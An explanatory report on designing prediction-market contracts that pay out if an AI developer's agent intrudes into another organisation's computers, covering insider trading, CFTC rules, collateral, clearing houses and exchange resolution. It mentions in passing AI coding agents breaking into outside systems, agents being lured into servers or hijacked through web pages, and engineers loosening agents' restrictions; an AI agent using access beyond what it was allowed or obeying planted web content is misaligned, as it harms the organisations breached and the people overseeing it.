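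The victim can also cheat. A trader could buy Yes contracts, set up a company with a poorly protected server, and lure the developer's agent into it. He would lose nothing and collect $1 a contract. The terms should therefore not count intrusions against any victim that holds contracts or has ties to someone who does. But honest buyers would then lose their protection against intrusions into their own systems. A milder rule would let a company hold Yes contracts covering its own systems, up to the amount of its proven loss.

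### What a delay is worth to an employee

Suppose an engineer at the developer has sold 10,000 of the sample contracts at 20 cents, receiving $2,000. On 14 February she finds an intrusion in the logs. She loses $8,000 overall if the evidence becomes public by 30 September, but keeps the $2,000 if it comes out on 1 October. The delay is therefore worth $10,000 to her, or $1 per contract, whatever price she sold at.

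She seldom controls the outcome completely. Say that an intrusion stays hidden past the deadline with a probability of 40% if she reports it to her managers and 90% if she does not. Her silence adds 50 percentage points. For *N* contracts and an added probability *d*, the expected gain from silence is

*N × d* dollars.

She gains 50 cents per contract, or $5,000 on 10,000 contracts. To keep her gain to $100, which few engineers would risk their jobs for, the limit must be 200 contracts. The same limit restrains an engineer on the other side of the market, who makes at most $160 if she buys 200 contracts at 20 cents after seeing the logs.

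The risk of dismissal would justify a higher limit. An engineer who would lose $200,000 if caught, and who puts the chance of that at 5%, has an expected loss of $10,000 from concealment. On these figures, she would expect to lose more than she gains by staying silent on any position below 20,000 contracts. But this limit works only if she fears an investigation and is not about to leave the company anyway.

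Limiting every trader to 200 contracts would nearly destroy the market. Selling one million contracts would take at least 5,000 sellers, and a company that wanted $1 million of protection could buy only $200. Exchanges could instead apply the low limit by default and raise it for traders who prove their identity, name their employer and declare that they have no access to the developer's systems.

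The long reporting period also helps. The engineer would have to hide the February intrusion for 228 days to get past 30 September, much longer than any of the disclosure delays in the 2026 cases. An intrusion on the last day of March would have to stay hidden for only 183 days.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

The obvious first step is to ban trading by the developer's staff, its contractors and evaluators, the resolver, and anyone who handles incident reports at an affected organization. Exchanges have enforced such bans. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the enforcement division of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) issued an advisory in February 2026 after an exchange closed two cases against its own members for alleged trading on material non-public information. One case concerned an editor for the YouTube creator MrBeast who had traded contracts about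 MrBeast's videos.

The MrBeast case shows that an exchange can catch an employee who trades on inside information, but an engineer can pass a tip to a friend instead. If an exchange takes back the profit and adds a fine of three times that amount, cheating is unprofitable on average only if the chance of being caught exceeds one in four. A ban on named groups also cannot cover people who can't be identified in advance, since anyone who can publish a web page might hijack an AI agent that reads it.

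Traders can also get around position limits by spreading contracts among relatives. Ten relatives with 200 contracts each hold 2,000 between them. To link their accounts, an exchange needs to know who its customers are and whom they work for. Developers could give the exchange a list of everyone with access to agents' logs to compare with its own records. Developers may refuse to protect privacy, and a list of employees would still leave out contractors and families.

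Regulators will gradually receive more trading data. National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule for certain event contracts backed by full deposits, with a guidebook on information that identifies traders. Parts of the rule take effect on 26 July 2027 at the earliest, almost four months after the sample contract's event window closes. Even then, regulators will not be able to tell from an account holder's name that she tests models for a developer's contractor.

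Excluding deliberate acts, so that a staged intrusion pays nothing, would bring back the question of motive, which the rewritten terms had removed. After a genuine intrusion, sellers could try to win by finding a disgruntled employee and arguing that he meant it to happen, or even by paying someone to confess. A narrower rule would leave the result at Yes and confiscate the winnings of anyone who helped cause the intrusion, so that innocent buyers still collect.

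When tampering has completely spoiled the result, an exchange can settle every contract at the last fair price, meaning the price before the tampering began. If that was 20 cents, the buyers of the sample contract get back their $200,000 and nobody profits. But a company that bought the contracts as protection loses $800,000 of that protection, even if the intrusion was real. The exchange must also decide when the price stopped being fair. If the saboteur's own purchases had pushed it from 20 to 35 cents, the choice between the two prices changes the total payout by $150,000. Sellers facing a Yes outcome also have a strong reason to allege tampering, because settling at 20 cents would spare them from owing $1 per contract.

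Confiscation does the least damage to honest traders of these remedies, and last-price settlement should be a last resort. Neither prevents misconduct if nobody discovers the culprit, so exchanges still need low default limits.

### The case for letting insiders trade

Some economists and lawyers think that markets should welcome insiders. Henry Manne's *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966) argues that an insider's purchases of company shares move the price towards its true value before any announcement, and that everyone who watches the price learns from it. The argument is attractive for AI safety because outsiders see little and developers often stay silent. If engineers who know that a safeguard does not work push the price of the sample contract from 20 to 60 cents, customers get a warning that they would not have got from a press release.

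Other traders pay for that warning. Glosten and Milgrom's 1985 model of a dealer, someone who offers both to buy and to sell, shows how. Assume that the dealer starts from a 20% chance of an intrusion, that 30% of traders are insiders who know the outcome, and that the rest are equally likely to buy or sell. If the answer is Yes, all the insiders and half of the others buy, which makes 65% of orders. If the answer is No, 35% of orders are purchases. After receiving an order to buy, the dealer should put the chance of Yes at

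(0.20 × 0.65) / (0.20 × 0.65 + 0.80 × 0.35) = 0.32.

To break even, he must charge 32 cents. By the same reasoning, he can pay only 12 cents to someone who wants to sell. If insiders make up 10% of traders, his prices are 23 and 17 cents. A company that wants protection and has no inside information therefore pays 12 cents above the fair price in the first market and 3 cents above it in the second. If enough such companies leave, insiders have nobody to trade with and the price stops reflecting what they know.

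The warning may also come late, because an insider who wants to buy 10,000 contracts cheaply has to keep her knowledge secret until she has finished buying.

The argument for letting insiders trade assumes that they know the outcome but cannot change it. This is roughly true of a researcher trading on a contract that pays for the discovery of a flaw, and in that case the information gained may well outweigh the harm. It is seldom true of a developer's staff trading on intrusions. An engineer who knows about a hidden intrusion can also help keep it hidden, and her sales then lower the price, suggesting to customers that they are safe. A bounty or whistleblower reward would pay her for the same knowledge without giving her a stake in the outcome.

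### What the US regulator requires

The CFTC regulates US exchanges that list event contracts. An exchange may certify that a new contract complies with the law and list it without waiting for approval. National Law Review's *Game Plan or Game Changer?* (2026) describes a staff advisory of 12 March 2026 that reminded exchanges to monitor trading in real time and to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. A contract whose outcome depends on one person's conduct is hard to reconcile with that listing rule. The sample contract comes close to this, since a single engineer may be able to cause or conceal an intrusion.

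Federal law also supports keeping the developer out of the market. One statutory category for event contracts covers occurrences "beyond the control of the parties", a condition that a developer trading contracts on its own agents would struggle to meet. Such a contract might still qualify under another category, so the wording does not completely bar developers from trading.

After an exchange certifies a contract, the CFTC can stay the listing under Regulation 40.2 while it pursues the exchange for false certification or considers a petition to change the terms. It can also review whether a contract is contrary to the public interest if the contract involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or activity that is illegal under federal or state law.

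On 4 December 2026, the CFTC approved a final rule for this second procedure. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the commission will consider several factors together:

- the contract's value for offsetting risk and discovering prices
- threats to the integrity of settlement
- the risk of manipulation or market disruption
- possible misuse of confidential information
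- the strain on the exchange's compliance systems

The sample contract does well on the first factor, because customers of an AI developer have few other ways to offset this risk. It does badly on the others unless the exchange adopts strong safeguards. The exchange has a chance to offer these under the timetable, because it receives the CFTC's written concerns by day 15 and may propose changes by day 30. The CFTC may issue an order by day 90.

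The commission has also identified some contracts it is likely to block. According to Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting*, the commission warns in its final rule that contracts on athletes' injuries raise public interest concerns. A player can injure himself or an opponent for money, and an engineer can loosen an AI agent's restrictions for the same reason. The comparison is imperfect because spectators and cameras watch the player, while the engineer's employer may hold the only record of what the engineer did.

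### Whether computer intrusion falls under review

A contract comes under review if its settlement depends on an event within one of the listed activities. Gayed (2026) reports in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* that the final rule keeps this test from the June proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (CFTC, 2026). In the proposal's examples, a contract on whether someone will commit murder involves unlawful activity, but a contract on whether a court will convict Bernard Madoff of fraud does not, because a conviction is a lawful act of the court.

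The sample contract looks more like the murder example because it settles on the intrusion itself, and breaking into computers is a federal crime. An exchange could argue that the federal statute punishes intentional access and that nobody at the developers intended the 2026 intrusions. That argument is weak for the rewritten contract, which covers intrusions regardless of motive, including deliberate ones. The contract would probably fall within the review, although the CFTC has not ruled on one like it.

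A contract that falls within the review can still be allowed, but this is much less likely if the CFTC classes it as terrorism. EconoTimes reports that the commission expects to find the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war contrary to the public interest. In June the CFTC included cyberterrorism in the terrorism category, meaning attacks that cause substantial destruction or disruption, involve coercion or intimidation, and have some link to a political or social group or ideology. Its example was a contract on a politically motivated or state-sponsored cyberattack that shuts down electricity transmission in New York for more than 24 hours.

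An ordinary intrusion by a coding agent is not terrorism, war or assassination, but general wording can still bring a contract into those categories. Under the June proposal, if a contract can pay out in several ways and one of them is such an activity, the CFTC would treat the contract as involving that activity unless the terms exclude it. For example, a contract on whether Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro leaves office would involve assassination, but one limited to electoral defeat, resignation and other peaceful departures would not. The sample contract should therefore exclude acts of war and attacks meant to coerce or intimidate for a political or social cause. This makes motive relevant again in rare cases, but that is a reasonable trade-off for a contract that an exchange can list.

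Drafters could try to avoid the review by making a lawful act the event that settles the contract, such as a developer's announcement or a regulator's published finding. Naming an official source to confirm an attack is not enough, because the CFTC classed the New York example as terrorism even though a federal cybersecurity agency has to attribute the attack. Settling on a developer's announcement also makes the insider problem worse, because the developer's managers fully control the announcement. A finding by a court or regulator is harder to manipulate, but may come years after the intrusion.

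A contract on an AI safety event is also unlikely to count as gaming. The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026) reports that the commission rejected a definition of gaming based on wagering and limited the term to the game itself.

Suppose the new rule were in force and an exchange listed the sample contract on 1 January. A review would have to start by 11 January and could end as late as 11 April, after the event window had closed. According to the June proposal, the CFTC could ask the exchange to suspend trading during the review but could not use the review to force it to do so. If the commission then banned the contract, traders would have their positions closed out. A buyer closed out at 20 cents would recover what she paid but lose her protection against an intrusion that had already happened and not yet come to light. An exchange can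 avoid this by seeking approval before listing.

The final rule takes effect 60 days after its publication in the Federal Register, in February 2027 at the earliest. Until then, exchanges remain subject to the older regulation, under which they "shall not" list contracts on the activities it names. The CFTC has acknowledged that it is unclear whether a ban under that text requires a separate finding, so the cautious course is to wait for the new rule.

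Congress could still remove the commission's discretion. The DEATH BETS Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in March 2026, would prohibit contracts on terrorism, assassination, war and individual deaths. It had evidently not become law by 4 December, since the final rule still leaves such contracts to case-by-case review. Schiff has also said he will push lawmakers to strike down the rule, though Hindustan Times notes that such a measure would have to survive a presidential veto. This second effort matters more for the sample contract, because the act would not ban contracts on ordinary intrusions, while striking down the rule would probably bring back the flat "shall not" for unlawful activity.

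### Offshore and play-money platforms

An offshore platform can list contracts that a US exchange would not, and public criticism may be the main check on what it offers. In March 2026, after a public outcry, Polymarket withdrew a market on whether a nuclear weapon would detonate. An offshore platform that does not check identities cannot enforce bans, position limits or employer lists, because traders who need only a cryptocurrency wallet can open several. Such a platform should keep contracts small when insiders can influence the event.

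On a play-money site such as Manifold, an engineer who hides an intrusion wins no real money. Insiders who share what they know there do little harm to other traders, but they also have little reason to share it.

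## Collateral and clearing houses

Even if an exchange lists the sample contract for real money, keeps insiders out and correctly resolves it as Yes, the sellers may not have the money to pay the buyers. The surest protection against this counterparty risk is to collect everything anyone might owe before trading begins.

### Full collateral

Under full collateral, each side deposits the most it could lose. For the sample contract, the buyers deposit $200,000 and the sellers deposit $800,000. The deposits total $1 million, which is exactly what the contracts pay, and the winning side takes all of it.

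The pot holds $1 per contract whatever happens to the price. If an alarming news report pushes the price to 60 cents and a buyer sells her contracts, the new holder pays her 60 cents each and takes over her claim. The pot doesn't change, so the original sellers don't have to add money.

Full collateral also gives sellers less reason to dispute an outcome just to delay payment. A seller who has already deposited $800,000 gains nothing from delay alone, though he may still contest a Yes because he hopes to win. A bounty sponsor can give researchers similar security by putting the reward in escrow before they start work.

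### Why margin calls fail for sudden events

Futures exchanges usually ask for margin, a deposit smaller than the largest possible loss. *FuturesMEX*, by Massacci, Ngo and colleagues, describes how margin works. At the end of each day, the clearing house values every position at the current price and moves the day's gains and losses between traders' accounts. If a trader's balance falls below a minimum, he receives a margin call, a demand for more money. If he does not pay, the clearing house closes his positions.

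If the sellers of the sample contract post 30 cents per contract instead of 80, their collateral and the buyers' 20 cents per contract total $500,000. If news of an intrusion then breaks overnight, the buyers are owed $1 million in the morning, and the collateral is $500,000 short. The exchange can issue margin calls, but by then it is asking the sellers to pay for a bet they have already lost.

The same deposit would be enough if the price rose by 5 cents a day. After the first day the sellers would owe another $50,000. If a seller failed to pay, the exchange would hold 50 cents for each of the seller's contracts and could pay another trader 25 cents to take over the obligation. When the price jumps to $1, nobody will take over the obligation for less than $1.

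Sudden jumps are common in prediction markets. Fan and colleagues found that 44% of the unscheduled events they studied were still priced below 50 cents a day before the first public report. At those prices, a 30-cent cushion would not cover an overnight jump to $1. Intrusions by AI agents may well surprise traders more often than wars do, because outsiders have no visible preparations, such as troop movements, to watch.

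A buyer who expects the sellers to abandon their deposits can expect to receive 50 cents if the contract resolves Yes. If the chance of an intrusion is 20%, her contract is worth 10 cents, half of what she paid.

Margin can also ruin a seller who turns out to be right. Suppose he sells 100,000 contracts at 20 cents, deposits $30,000 and has no other cash. A rumour pushes the price to 50 cents, the exchange closes his position, and he loses his deposit. A week later the developer shows that the rumour was false. With full collateral he could have waited and kept the $20,000 the buyers paid him. A disputed resolution is likely to cause such swings, because each leaked document changes traders' guesses about the ruling.

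To survive any jump from 20 cents, the sellers would have to post 80 cents, which is full collateral again.

### What locked money costs

Full collateral is expensive when the event is unlikely. A seller who charges 2 cents for a contract must lock up 98 cents of his own money to earn them. Let *p* be the probability of the event, *r* the yearly interest that traders forgo on their deposits, and *T* the number of years until payment. A seller who charges *s* gains *s − p* on average and forgoes interest of *rT*(1 − *s*). He breaks even when these are equal, so the lowest price he can accept is

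(*p* + *rT*) / (1 + *rT*).

A buyer who pays *b* forgoes *rTb*. The most she should pay is

*p* / (1 + *rT*).

For a 1% event, 4% interest and a wait of 18 months, the seller needs at least 6.6 cents and the buyer will pay at most 0.9 cents, so they can't trade even though both know the true probability. The gap between their prices is *rT*/(1 + *rT*), about 5.7 cents here, whatever the probability of the event. A gap that size prevents trade in a contract worth one cent, though it is only a nuisance for one worth 20 cents.

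People who disagree about the probability can trade only if the buyer's estimate exceeds the seller's by at least *rT*, which is six percentage points in this example. A buyer who wants protection against a loss may also accept a worse price, as people do when they buy insurance.

The gap makes low prices hard to interpret. Suppose enthusiasts push a contract with the same *r* and *T* to 5 cents. No informed seller will correct the price, because even if the event were impossible, he would need a price of 5.7 cents to cover his lost interest. An informed buyer will buy only if she puts the probability above 5.3%. A price of 5 cents is therefore consistent with any probability from zero to 5.3%, which is an important limitation for contracts on rare AI disasters.

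Interest on collateral narrows the gap, and a dispute widens it by lengthening *T*.

| Terms for a 1% event | Seller's lowest price | Buyer's highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Full collateral for 18 months, no interest paid | 6.6 cents | 0.9 cents |
| The same, with 3% interest paid on deposits | 2.5 cents | 1.0 cent |
| No interest paid, and a dispute adds six months | 8.3 cents | 0.9 cents |
| Sellers post 30 cents for 18 months and always pay in full | 2.8 cents | 0.9 cents |

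The last row is the best argument for margin. A reliable seller who posts 30 cents needs much less compensation than one who posts nearly $1. But buyers cannot easily tell a reliable seller from one who will default. Paying interest on full deposits avoids that risk and lowers the reliable seller's price even further.

On the sample contract's $1 million pot, each month of dispute costs the winners about $3,300 in interest. Traders who expect disputes will price them in, so vague terms make a contract more expensive even if nobody contests the result. A platform can make frivolous challenges costly by requiring a bond from anyone who disputes an outcome. Under the 30-cent margin scheme, by contrast, the losers would profit from delay, because sellers who owed another $500,000 could earn about $10,000 on it during a six-month dispute.

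### How a clearing house works

On most derivatives exchanges, a clearing house holds the deposits and keeps track of who owes what. Its first step is novation, the replacement of the original contract. Kalshi Klear's *Derivatives Clearing Organization Rules* (June 2025 version) describe how this works for Kalshi, a US prediction exchange. When Klear accepts a trade, it replaces the contract between buyer and seller with a separate contract between Klear and each of them, so the two traders no longer owe each other anything.

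The second step is netting, which cancels offsetting positions. In Vela's example of protection against software bugs, Carlos depended on Mallory, who depended on Eve. If a clearing house had taken over both trades, Mallory's purchase would have cancelled her sale, and she would have left with her $5 profit. Carlos would have had a claim on the clearing house, backed by Eve's deposit.

Netting can also reduce the collateral needed for related contracts, such as those that share an event window but have different reporting deadlines. A trader who thinks an intrusion will come to light late buys the December contract at 20 cents and sells the June one at 12. Separately, the two positions require deposits of 20 and 88 cents. But any evidence that triggers the June contract also triggers the December one, so the trader can lose at most 8 cents. A clearing house that nets the positions needs a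 deposit of 8 cents instead of $1.08.

Klear defines a trader's largest loss as total exposure minus the lowest possible settlement value of the positions, which seems to allow this saving. The saving is safe only if the same resolver rules on both contracts. Different resolvers could rule Yes in June and No in December, which would leave the trader owing $1.

A clearing house that accepts margin also needs a plan for when a member defaults. It declares the member in default, takes over the member's positions, and sells them or pays someone to take them. It then covers any losses from several funds in a fixed order, usually starting with the defaulter's own deposits, then some of the clearing house's capital, and then a default fund to which all members contribute.

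### Nasdaq Clearing's loss in 2018

Nasdaq Clearing, a Swedish clearing house whose products include electricity contracts, used all these funds in September 2018. Einar Aas, a Norwegian power trader who was himself a clearing member, had bet on the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices. According to *Deconstructing default*, published by the futures trade association FIA, the gap widened on 10 September by 17 times its average move in earlier sessions. Aas missed a margin call that day, and Nasdaq Clearing began default procedures early the next morning.

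Nasdaq Clearing closed all his positions within 48 hours through an auction. It invited four of the market's 166 members to bid, according to its *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018). The remaining loss was €114 million.

The table shows who paid, next to an invented case in which one seller of the sample contract posts 30 cents per contract and defaults on all one million contracts. The buyers have already paid in $200,000, so the clearing house needs another $800,000.

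| Order | Source of money | Nasdaq Clearing, 2018 | Sample contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defaulter's margin | All of it | $300,000 |
| 2 | Defaulter's share of the default fund | All of it | $50,000 |
| 3 | Clearing house's own capital | €7 million | $50,000 |
| 4 | Other members' shares of the default fund | €107 million | $400,000 |

Nasdaq Clearing notified the other members on Thursday 13 September that they had until Monday to refill the fund. Gulf Times' *Nasdaq restores Nordic clearing buffer after power* reports that they would have faced default themselves if they had not paid. They replaced the full €107 million on time. Some of them may already have been short of cash, since a shock large enough to ruin one member can also strain those who must cover the loss, and FX Markets' *Nasdaq default came at time of mass margin breaches* found that many clearing members had margin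 breaches in the same period.

It is still unclear whether better margin calculations would have prevented the loss. Nasdaq Clearing called the price move a "Black Swan". In January 2021, the Swedish regulator Finansinspektionen gave the company a warning and a fine of SEK 300 million for serious deficiencies, some of them connected with the default (*Nasdaq Clearing receives warning and administrative fine of MSEK 300*, 2021). A Stockholm court later upheld the fine, which PostTrade 360 put at about €30 million.

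The regulator had found a configuration error that led the company to demand too little margin on at least one separate occasion. But Finansinspektionen (2021) clarified that it had not evaluated or established whether the error caused the 2018 losses. It also closed another case, described in its *Investigation concerning risk management*.

Nasdaq's own capital covered only 6% of the €114 million. After the default, Nasdaq added 200 million kronor (about €19 million) to be spent before the members' money, at first for 90 days and then, as Nasdaq Clearing (2018) announced in December, until further notice. The added capital gives members more protection and the clearing house a stronger reason to demand enough margin.

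A margined contract on an AI intrusion would be harder to manage than Aas's portfolio. If the contract normally moves by 1 cent a day, a jump from 20 cents to $1 is 80 times the normal move. Auctioning a defaulter's positions would also be useless, because a confirmed intrusion leaves nothing to bet on. Bidders for Aas's positions might hope to profit because electricity prices can fall back.

Event contracts are easier to collateralize than electricity contracts, where no one can say in advance how far a price gap might widen. The seller of an event contract can never owe more than $1, so a clearing house can collect the whole amount upfront and do without a default fund.

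### Kalshi Klear and the limits on margin

Kalshi has run a regulated exchange since November 2020 and a registered clearing house, Kalshi Klear, since August 2024, according to a comment letter from Kalshi (2026). A CFTC letter shows that another clearing house, LedgerX, cleared Kalshi's contracts before Klear took over.

Kalshi Klear checks a trader's account before accepting each trade and rejects any trade that the account cannot fully cover. It accepts only US dollars as collateral and keeps no default fund. US law requires clearing houses to have enough resources for extreme market conditions and a year of operating costs. Klear said in a filing with the regulator that it meets this requirement through full collateral and fees.

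Full collateral also eases the conflict of interest in Pandey and Snekkenes's design, where the clearing house could save money by ruling for an insolvent trader because it would have to cover that trader's debt if the trader lost. Klear and the Kalshi exchange have the same owner, but the owner has no debt to cover under either ruling when both sides have deposited everything they could owe. The conflict would return if traders could deposit only part of that amount as margin.

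Some of Klear's other rules are less favourable to long contracts on AI events. They let Klear invest deposits in US government securities and similar assets, pay traders a floating rate that it sets itself, and keep the rest of the profit. A seller who expects to wait nine months therefore doesn't know how much interest he will forgo. Suppose the sample contract has a 20% probability of paying out and traders could earn 4% interest elsewhere. If deposits earn nothing, a seller on 1 January needs at least 22.3 cents, while a buyer will pay at most 19.4. A guaranteed rate of 3% would shrink this gap from 2.9 cents to 0.7. Drafters of long contracts should ask the clearing house to fix a rate or a formula for it.

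Klear's payments are final, except for corrections of errors. Lawyers could argue about whether a ruling counts as an error if later evidence contradicts it. The sample contract's 30-day wait before a Yes settles is therefore worth the small amount of interest it costs.

In 2026 Kalshi began to move beyond fully collateralized event contracts. A May order from the CFTC (2026) covers its bitcoin perpetual future, which has no expiry date, trades around the clock, and has its positions revalued continuously. Continuous revaluation suits bitcoin, which always has a market price, better than a contract on an intrusion, which may stay hidden until someone announces it.

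Other clearing houses already have permission to handle both fully collateralized and margined products. According to FX News Group's *CFTC approves amended order of registration for Cboe Clear Digital*, the CFTC allowed Cboe Clear Digital to add margined futures on digital assets to its fully collateralized business. If a clearing house that handles both keeps all deposits in one pool, it might use the deposits of event-contract buyers to cover a bitcoin trader's default. Klear's June 2025 rules, which predate the bitcoin contract, separate deposits by trading platform. Buyers on a platform that offers both products would be better protected if deposits were also separated by product.

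On 3 December 2026 the CFTC proposed to limit margin for traders who deal with a clearing house directly rather than through a futures commission merchant, a broker that holds customers' money and passes on their trades. InGame, a gambling news site, gives Robinhood as an example of such a broker for Kalshi contracts.

According to Coin Insider's *CFTC Proposes Marketing and Trading Incentive Rules*, the proposal would let direct traders hold only fully collateralized positions. A designated broker would have to run customer checks on them and explain the risks, while the clearing house kept their deposits. UA.News' *US regulator proposes protections for prediction market clients*, which relays a CoinDesk report, says the proposal could also stop traders from using credit cards as collateral. Deposits made on credit would move the risk of nonpayment from the buyer to the card company.

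The proposal would write Klear's existing practice for event contracts into federal rules, but brokers' customers could still trade on margin. If a seller could not pay, the broker's own capital would cover the debt. This would give buyers some protection, although a broker with many customers on the same side of an AI contract could fail along with them.

The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and the changes would take effect six months after a final rule. The earliest they could take effect is August 2027, when the sample contract would already be in its reporting period.

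### When the owner fails or a court intervenes

Full collateral ensures that enough money is deposited, but those deposits could still be lost if the clearing house's owner goes bankrupt and its creditors claim them. The clearing house LedgerX belonged to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt. Because LedgerX was registered with the CFTC, it had to keep customers' money separate from its own. The Block reports that the commission cites the case in its December proposal because the customers' funds survived FTX's collapse.

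The case applies well to event contracts, especially because LedgerX later cleared Kalshi's. However, it involved the failure of a clearing house's owner, so it provides little evidence of what would happen if a clearing house itself went bankrupt. The CFTC's *Protection of Clearing Member Funds Held by Derivatives Clearing Organizations* (2024) addressed that situation by proposing that clearing houses keep members' funds in separate accounts, at institutions that acknowledge in writing that the money belongs to the members.

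The December proposal would add a daily check of what the clearing house owes its members against what its banks hold. The figures would need approval from someone who did not prepare them and does not report to the person who did. This check matters as much as the legal rule, because separate accounts help only if the money is in them.

A court can also undo well-collateralised trades. In July 2026 a Michigan state court ordered Kalshi to cancel certain trades involving state residents. The CFTC (2026) quotes Kalshi's warning that it would have to restrict trading in Michigan, check traders' locations, and possibly deal with positions Michigan residents already held. MLex's *US CFTC exercises emergency authority, orders Kalshi to fulfill pending trades* (2026) reports that on 14 July the commission used its emergency powers to stay the court's order and told Kalshi to honour the trades.

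A partial cancellation can leave the clearing house short of collateral. Suppose Michigan residents had sold 50,000 of the one million sample contracts. If the clearing house returns their $40,000, only the buyers' $10,000 remains as collateral for those contracts, which would pay $50,000 if the outcome is Yes. The clearing house must cover the $40,000 shortfall or also cancel 50,000 contracts on the buyers' side. But novation and netting have removed any link between particular buyers and sellers, so it has no obvious way to choose which buyers' contracts to cancel.

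Who gains from a cancellation also depends on its date. If Michigan buyers get back the 20 cents they paid per contract when it trades at 90 cents, they lose 70 cents of value on each one. If the price has fallen to 2 cents, they gain 18 cents per contract at the sellers' expense.

The CFTC's intervention has protected the trades for now, but the wider conflict between the commission and the states is still in the courts and could reach the Supreme Court. Contract terms cannot overrule a judge, but they can specify in advance how the exchange will divide a forced cancellation among buyers, for example by reducing every buyer's position by 5% in the case above and refunding each buyer at the price they paid.

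### Payment after a catastrophe

A seller's default matters to the buyer only if the event happens, and the event itself may cause the default. Suppose an insurer has a 2% chance of failing in an ordinary year but a 40% chance after a major AI disaster. A buyer who gives the disaster a 1% chance might use the 2% figure and value an unsecured contract that pays $1 at 0.98 cents. The correct value is $1 × 0.01 × 0.60, or 0.6 cents. The natural sellers of AI contracts include developers, investors in AI companies and cyber insurers, all of whom could lose money at the same time as the buyers.

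Spreading the risk over many contracts does not help if one cause can trigger them all. An insurer might sell a $1 million contract on each of ten developers and keep $3 million in reserve, because it expects to pay out on no more than three in any year. If the developers' agents share a tool with a serious flaw, all ten contracts could be triggered in the same week, and the insurer would owe $10 million. A default fund would be vulnerable to the same shock if its members had sold similar contracts.

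Full collateral solves this problem as long as banks, payment systems and the clearing house keep working. If an attack shut down payments for a week, buyers would be paid late but would not lose their money, provided the records of who owns what survived. The clearing house should therefore keep offline copies of those records and spread deposits over several banks. Klear's rules allow it to take special action in emergencies, including a failure of the payment system. Buyers who need cash quickly after an attack should not assume they would be paid on the normal schedule.

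In a worse disaster, money itself loses its use. Let *x* be the share of a dollar's normal value that the buyer expects to get from a payout after the event. The most she should pay is then

*px* / (1 + *rT*).

For a 10% event, 4% interest and an 18-month wait, the price is 9.4 cents if payouts keep their full value and 4.7 cents if they keep half. For human extinction, *x* is zero, so the price is zero however likely extinction is. Market prices are therefore least informative about the most severe events.

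Two people who disagree about whether such a catastrophe will happen can reverse the order of payment. The sceptic pays the worried person now, and she repays him with interest if the catastrophe has not happened when the bet ends. Suppose he pays $100, the bet lasts three years, and both discount future money at 4% a year. He thinks the catastrophe is impossible, so he wants at least $112 back. She gives it a 10% chance, so she expects to repay with 90% probability and can promise up to $124. Both would accept any repayment between these amounts.

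This arrangement moves the counterparty risk to the sceptic, because the worried person may have spent the money. If she deposits the repayment as security, she loses the use of her money before the catastrophe, and having that use was the reason for the bet. Such bets can work between people who trust each other, but they are poorly suited to an exchange where strangers trade.

Contracts on smaller events avoid much of the difficulty. The sample contract covers an intrusion that banks, courts and both parties will almost certainly survive. If such intrusions become more frequent before a larger disaster, the prices of contracts on them could give some warning of it, and the winners could still spend their money.

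### Doing without a clearing house

Traders who distrust any central body can try to replace it with software. In 2018, Massacci and colleagues presented a design for a distributed futures exchange. Traders see all the orders in the market but not who placed them. Each trader keeps her cash and contracts secret and uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that she can meet her obligations. When a task depends on several traders' secrets, they compute the answer jointly without revealing their inputs.

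Secrecy about holdings protects traders from being forced out of their positions. In the paper's example, Alice has $1,400 in cash and has sold 90 contracts priced at $10. Buying them back would cost $900, so she is $500 in credit. If the price reaches $16, buying them back would cost $1,440, and she is $40 short. Traders who know her position can post higher offers to buy, push up the price until the exchange closes her out, and then withdraw the offers. They profit from her forced exit even if the price falls again immediately.

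The same example shows the main difficulty with margin in a distributed market. Alice's proof that she can pay is valid at $10 but no longer valid at $16, even though she has done nothing in between. The protocol must detect this and close her position, because no central exchange covers her losses. If the price jumped straight to $30, she would owe $1,300 more than she has. A cryptographic proof that she can pay at the current price doesn't protect her counterparties against such a jump.

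Some participants might also abandon a joint calculation after seeing a result they dislike. Massacci and colleagues propose confiscating the stake of anyone who does so. This punishes deliberate sabotage but does little to deter a trader whose losses already exceed her stake.

The prototype was slow by the standards of major exchanges, but on a large rented server it could process a day's trading in lean hog futures within a day. The busiest day for hog futures in the data had 33 traders and 6,709 orders, compared with 520 traders and 376,075 orders for the most heavily traded futures in the world. Contracts on AI safety events would probably be closer in size to the hog futures market, so the prototype's speed need not rule out the design.

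Full collateral makes most of this machinery unnecessary. A seller of the sample contract who has locked 80 cents can pay at any market price, and no later trade can invalidate the proof. Rivals cannot force him out by moving the market. A fairly simple blockchain program could hold both sides' deposits and release them to the winners, but the deposits would then normally be in digital tokens, whose value might fall below a dollar.

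The program would also remove the risk posed by the clearing house's owner, but would add risks from faulty code and stolen keys. It could not determine whether an AI agent had broken into another organisation's computers, so whoever supplied that answer would control the full $1 million.

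## When the exchange decides

On a US exchange, the company that runs the market usually decides how its contracts resolve. Kalshi, the best-documented example, writes the terms, reads the evidence and announces the result. Its procedure can settle most football bets within hours, but the sample contract would be much harder to settle because the evidence is technical and the developer holds most of it.

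### From template to ruling

Kalshi has more than 500 contract templates. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Paypers, one employee fills in a template and a second reviews it. Harrison, an AI tool that Kalshi built on Anthropic's Claude model, checks for ambiguous wording and recommends changes. Kalshi then waits one or two hours before opening trading, and it offers a bounty to users who find flaws.

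An hour or two is enough time to notice an obvious gap. For example, *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* (Shepstone, 2026) lists a 2025 contract on a soccer match that had no option for a draw. But few outsiders could work through the sample contract's eight open questions in that time.

After the event, one employee enters an outcome and a second determines it independently. Harrison checks whether both match its suggested answer. Harder cases, such as a Supreme Court ruling, get another review that can include the chief regulatory officer. Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, a help page, says a decision takes from one hour to more than 12, depending mainly on when the settlement source's data arrive. Traders can submit a "Request to Settle", but staff don't have to act on it.

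These checks should catch most clerical errors. They protect less well against a doubtful reading of the terms, because both employees work for the company that wrote them.

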